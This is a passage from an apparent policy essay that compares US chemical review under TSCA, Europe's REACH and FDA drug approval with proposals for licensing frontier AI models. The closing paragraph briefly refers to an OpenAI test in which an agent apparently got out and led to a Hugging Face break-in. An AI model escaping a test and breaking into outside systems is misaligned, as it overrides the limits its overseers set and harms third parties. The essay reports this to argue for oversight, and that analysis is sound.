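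New submissions may also have fallen. In 2016 the EPA put them at about 1,000 a year, and in fiscal 2024 GAO counted 192 notices and 242 exemption requests. If both figures cover the same kinds of submission, the total fell by more than half. Some companies may have given up on new chemicals because of the law, as drug companies may have done after 1962, but nobody has ruled out other causes.

The EPA blames its chemical review delays on a lack of staff and money, while GAO blames the lack of a standard review process, according to Borst's *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (2025). ICIS's *US TSCA missing deadlines for chem reviews* (2022) reported that the agency had less than half the resources it said it needed. Before 2016, the EPA had to assess the risks of only about 20 percent of new chemicals.

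Richard Engler, an industry witness, instead blamed vague legal terms such as "may present unreasonable risk" in testimony to senators in March, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Michal Freedhoff, a former EPA official, said at the same hearing that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. All of these explanations could be right. Poor management and tight budgets cause much more delay when an agency must decide every case, because nothing can go ahead until it finishes.

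By 1 June 2026 the backlog was 571 submissions, more than the EPA had received in all of fiscal 2024. The agency found only 13 submissions "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk that year, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). It decided that every other submission it finished reviewing might present such a risk and therefore needed an order. Engler told senators that the EPA restricts even some biodegradable substances that appear on its own list of safer ingredients. These figures describe the review process and don't measure its effect on people's health.

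When evidence about a chemical's safety is inconclusive, the EPA can issue an order that lets a company produce it under conditions, rather than ban it entirely. The agency then normally extends similar conditions to other manufacturers. An AI regulator could use similar orders to impose the staged access suggested earlier for the pathogen model.

But the 2016 law still doesn't require manufacturers to run any particular safety tests, so the EPA often has to estimate a new chemical's risks from similar ones. The manufacturer has to wait for the EPA's finding but doesn't have to produce the evidence for it. An AI law that required approval but left testing up to the developer would create the same problem.

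Senate Republicans have proposed a partial return to comparing new chemicals with older products. Their 2026 draft would exempt some chemicals that are even marginally less toxic than one already on the market, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August not to weaken the act. This comparison helps if the new chemical replaces a more toxic one, but not if people use both.

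### No data, no market in Europe

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and relies more on the burden of production. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with more data required for larger quantities. In REACH, this rule is called "no data, no market". Companies also had to register substances already in use, in stages that ended in 2018.

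Most substances don't need approval. A company can normally start production three weeks after submitting its file if the European Chemicals Agency doesn't object. But for certain very dangerous substances, companies must get authorization by showing either that they control the risks adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists.

The EU's REACH law clearly made companies produce more information, because they had to register more than 20,000 substances to keep selling them. But much of that information was poor. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found that roughly three-quarters of the files it checked lacked important safety data, though it had chosen files that looked weak. It is much harder to tell whether REACH made people healthier, since chemical exposure can take decades to cause disease and other rules changed during the same period.

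A similar law for AI would bar developers from releasing a model until they had run specified tests, but would not require an official to judge the results before release. That would avoid a backlog like the EPA's. It would also let developers release models on the basis of bad tests, so the regulator would have to check many of the files soon after they arrived.

### Whether AI models are enough like drugs

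Andrew Tutt made an early case for a drug-style regulator in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs, because experts may not understand exactly how either works and have to rely on testing. *Certified Safe* recommends several preparatory steps before governments apply approval rules to frontier models.

In a 2024 paper on whether AI needs its own FDA, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for AI. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They still thought that better tests and experience with other rules could make approval more workable.

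Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that licensing AI models is neither feasible nor effective. They have also argued that safety depends on more than the model, because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who receives it and what they do with it. A drug's effects depend on the patient too, but the FDA approves it for stated uses and trials can test it on people with the relevant disease, whereas nobody can list all the uses of a frontier model.

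A recent chemical case shows that judging a product as a whole could create legal problems. In 2020 the EPA examined 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk. It later replaced those findings with a single judgment on the whole chemical, which it relied on to ban most uses. The Fifth Circuit threw out both the judgment and the rule on 15 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026). Congress should therefore state explicitly that an AI regulator may judge a model as a whole, or specify the dangerous uses it must examine.

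Drug trials are also better suited to measuring common effects than rare disasters. A trial can show whether patients recover more often, and it doesn't have to account for patients trying to use the drug to kill thousands of other people. The Cambridge trial of novices shows that researchers can run controlled trials of AI, though not fast enough to keep up with new models.

Supporters can answer that requiring proof can improve the science. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter credits the FDA with helping to shape the modern system of phased clinical trials, which did not exist in its present form when Congress first asked for evidence of safety. This is a good reason not to reject an approval requirement just because today's AI tests are weak, though AI researchers may not find an equally good method before it is needed.

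The comparison with drugs works better for harm that occurs before sale. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must now submit its plan to the FDA and normally wait 30 days, and the agency can halt the trial at any time. Developers test their models too often to do this for every AI experiment, but Congress could require notice of the few tests in which a developer turns off a model's safeguards or might give the model a route to the internet. It could also let CAISI stop a test if the precautions looked weak. Such a rule would have covered the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, provided OpenAI recognized beforehand that its agent might get out.
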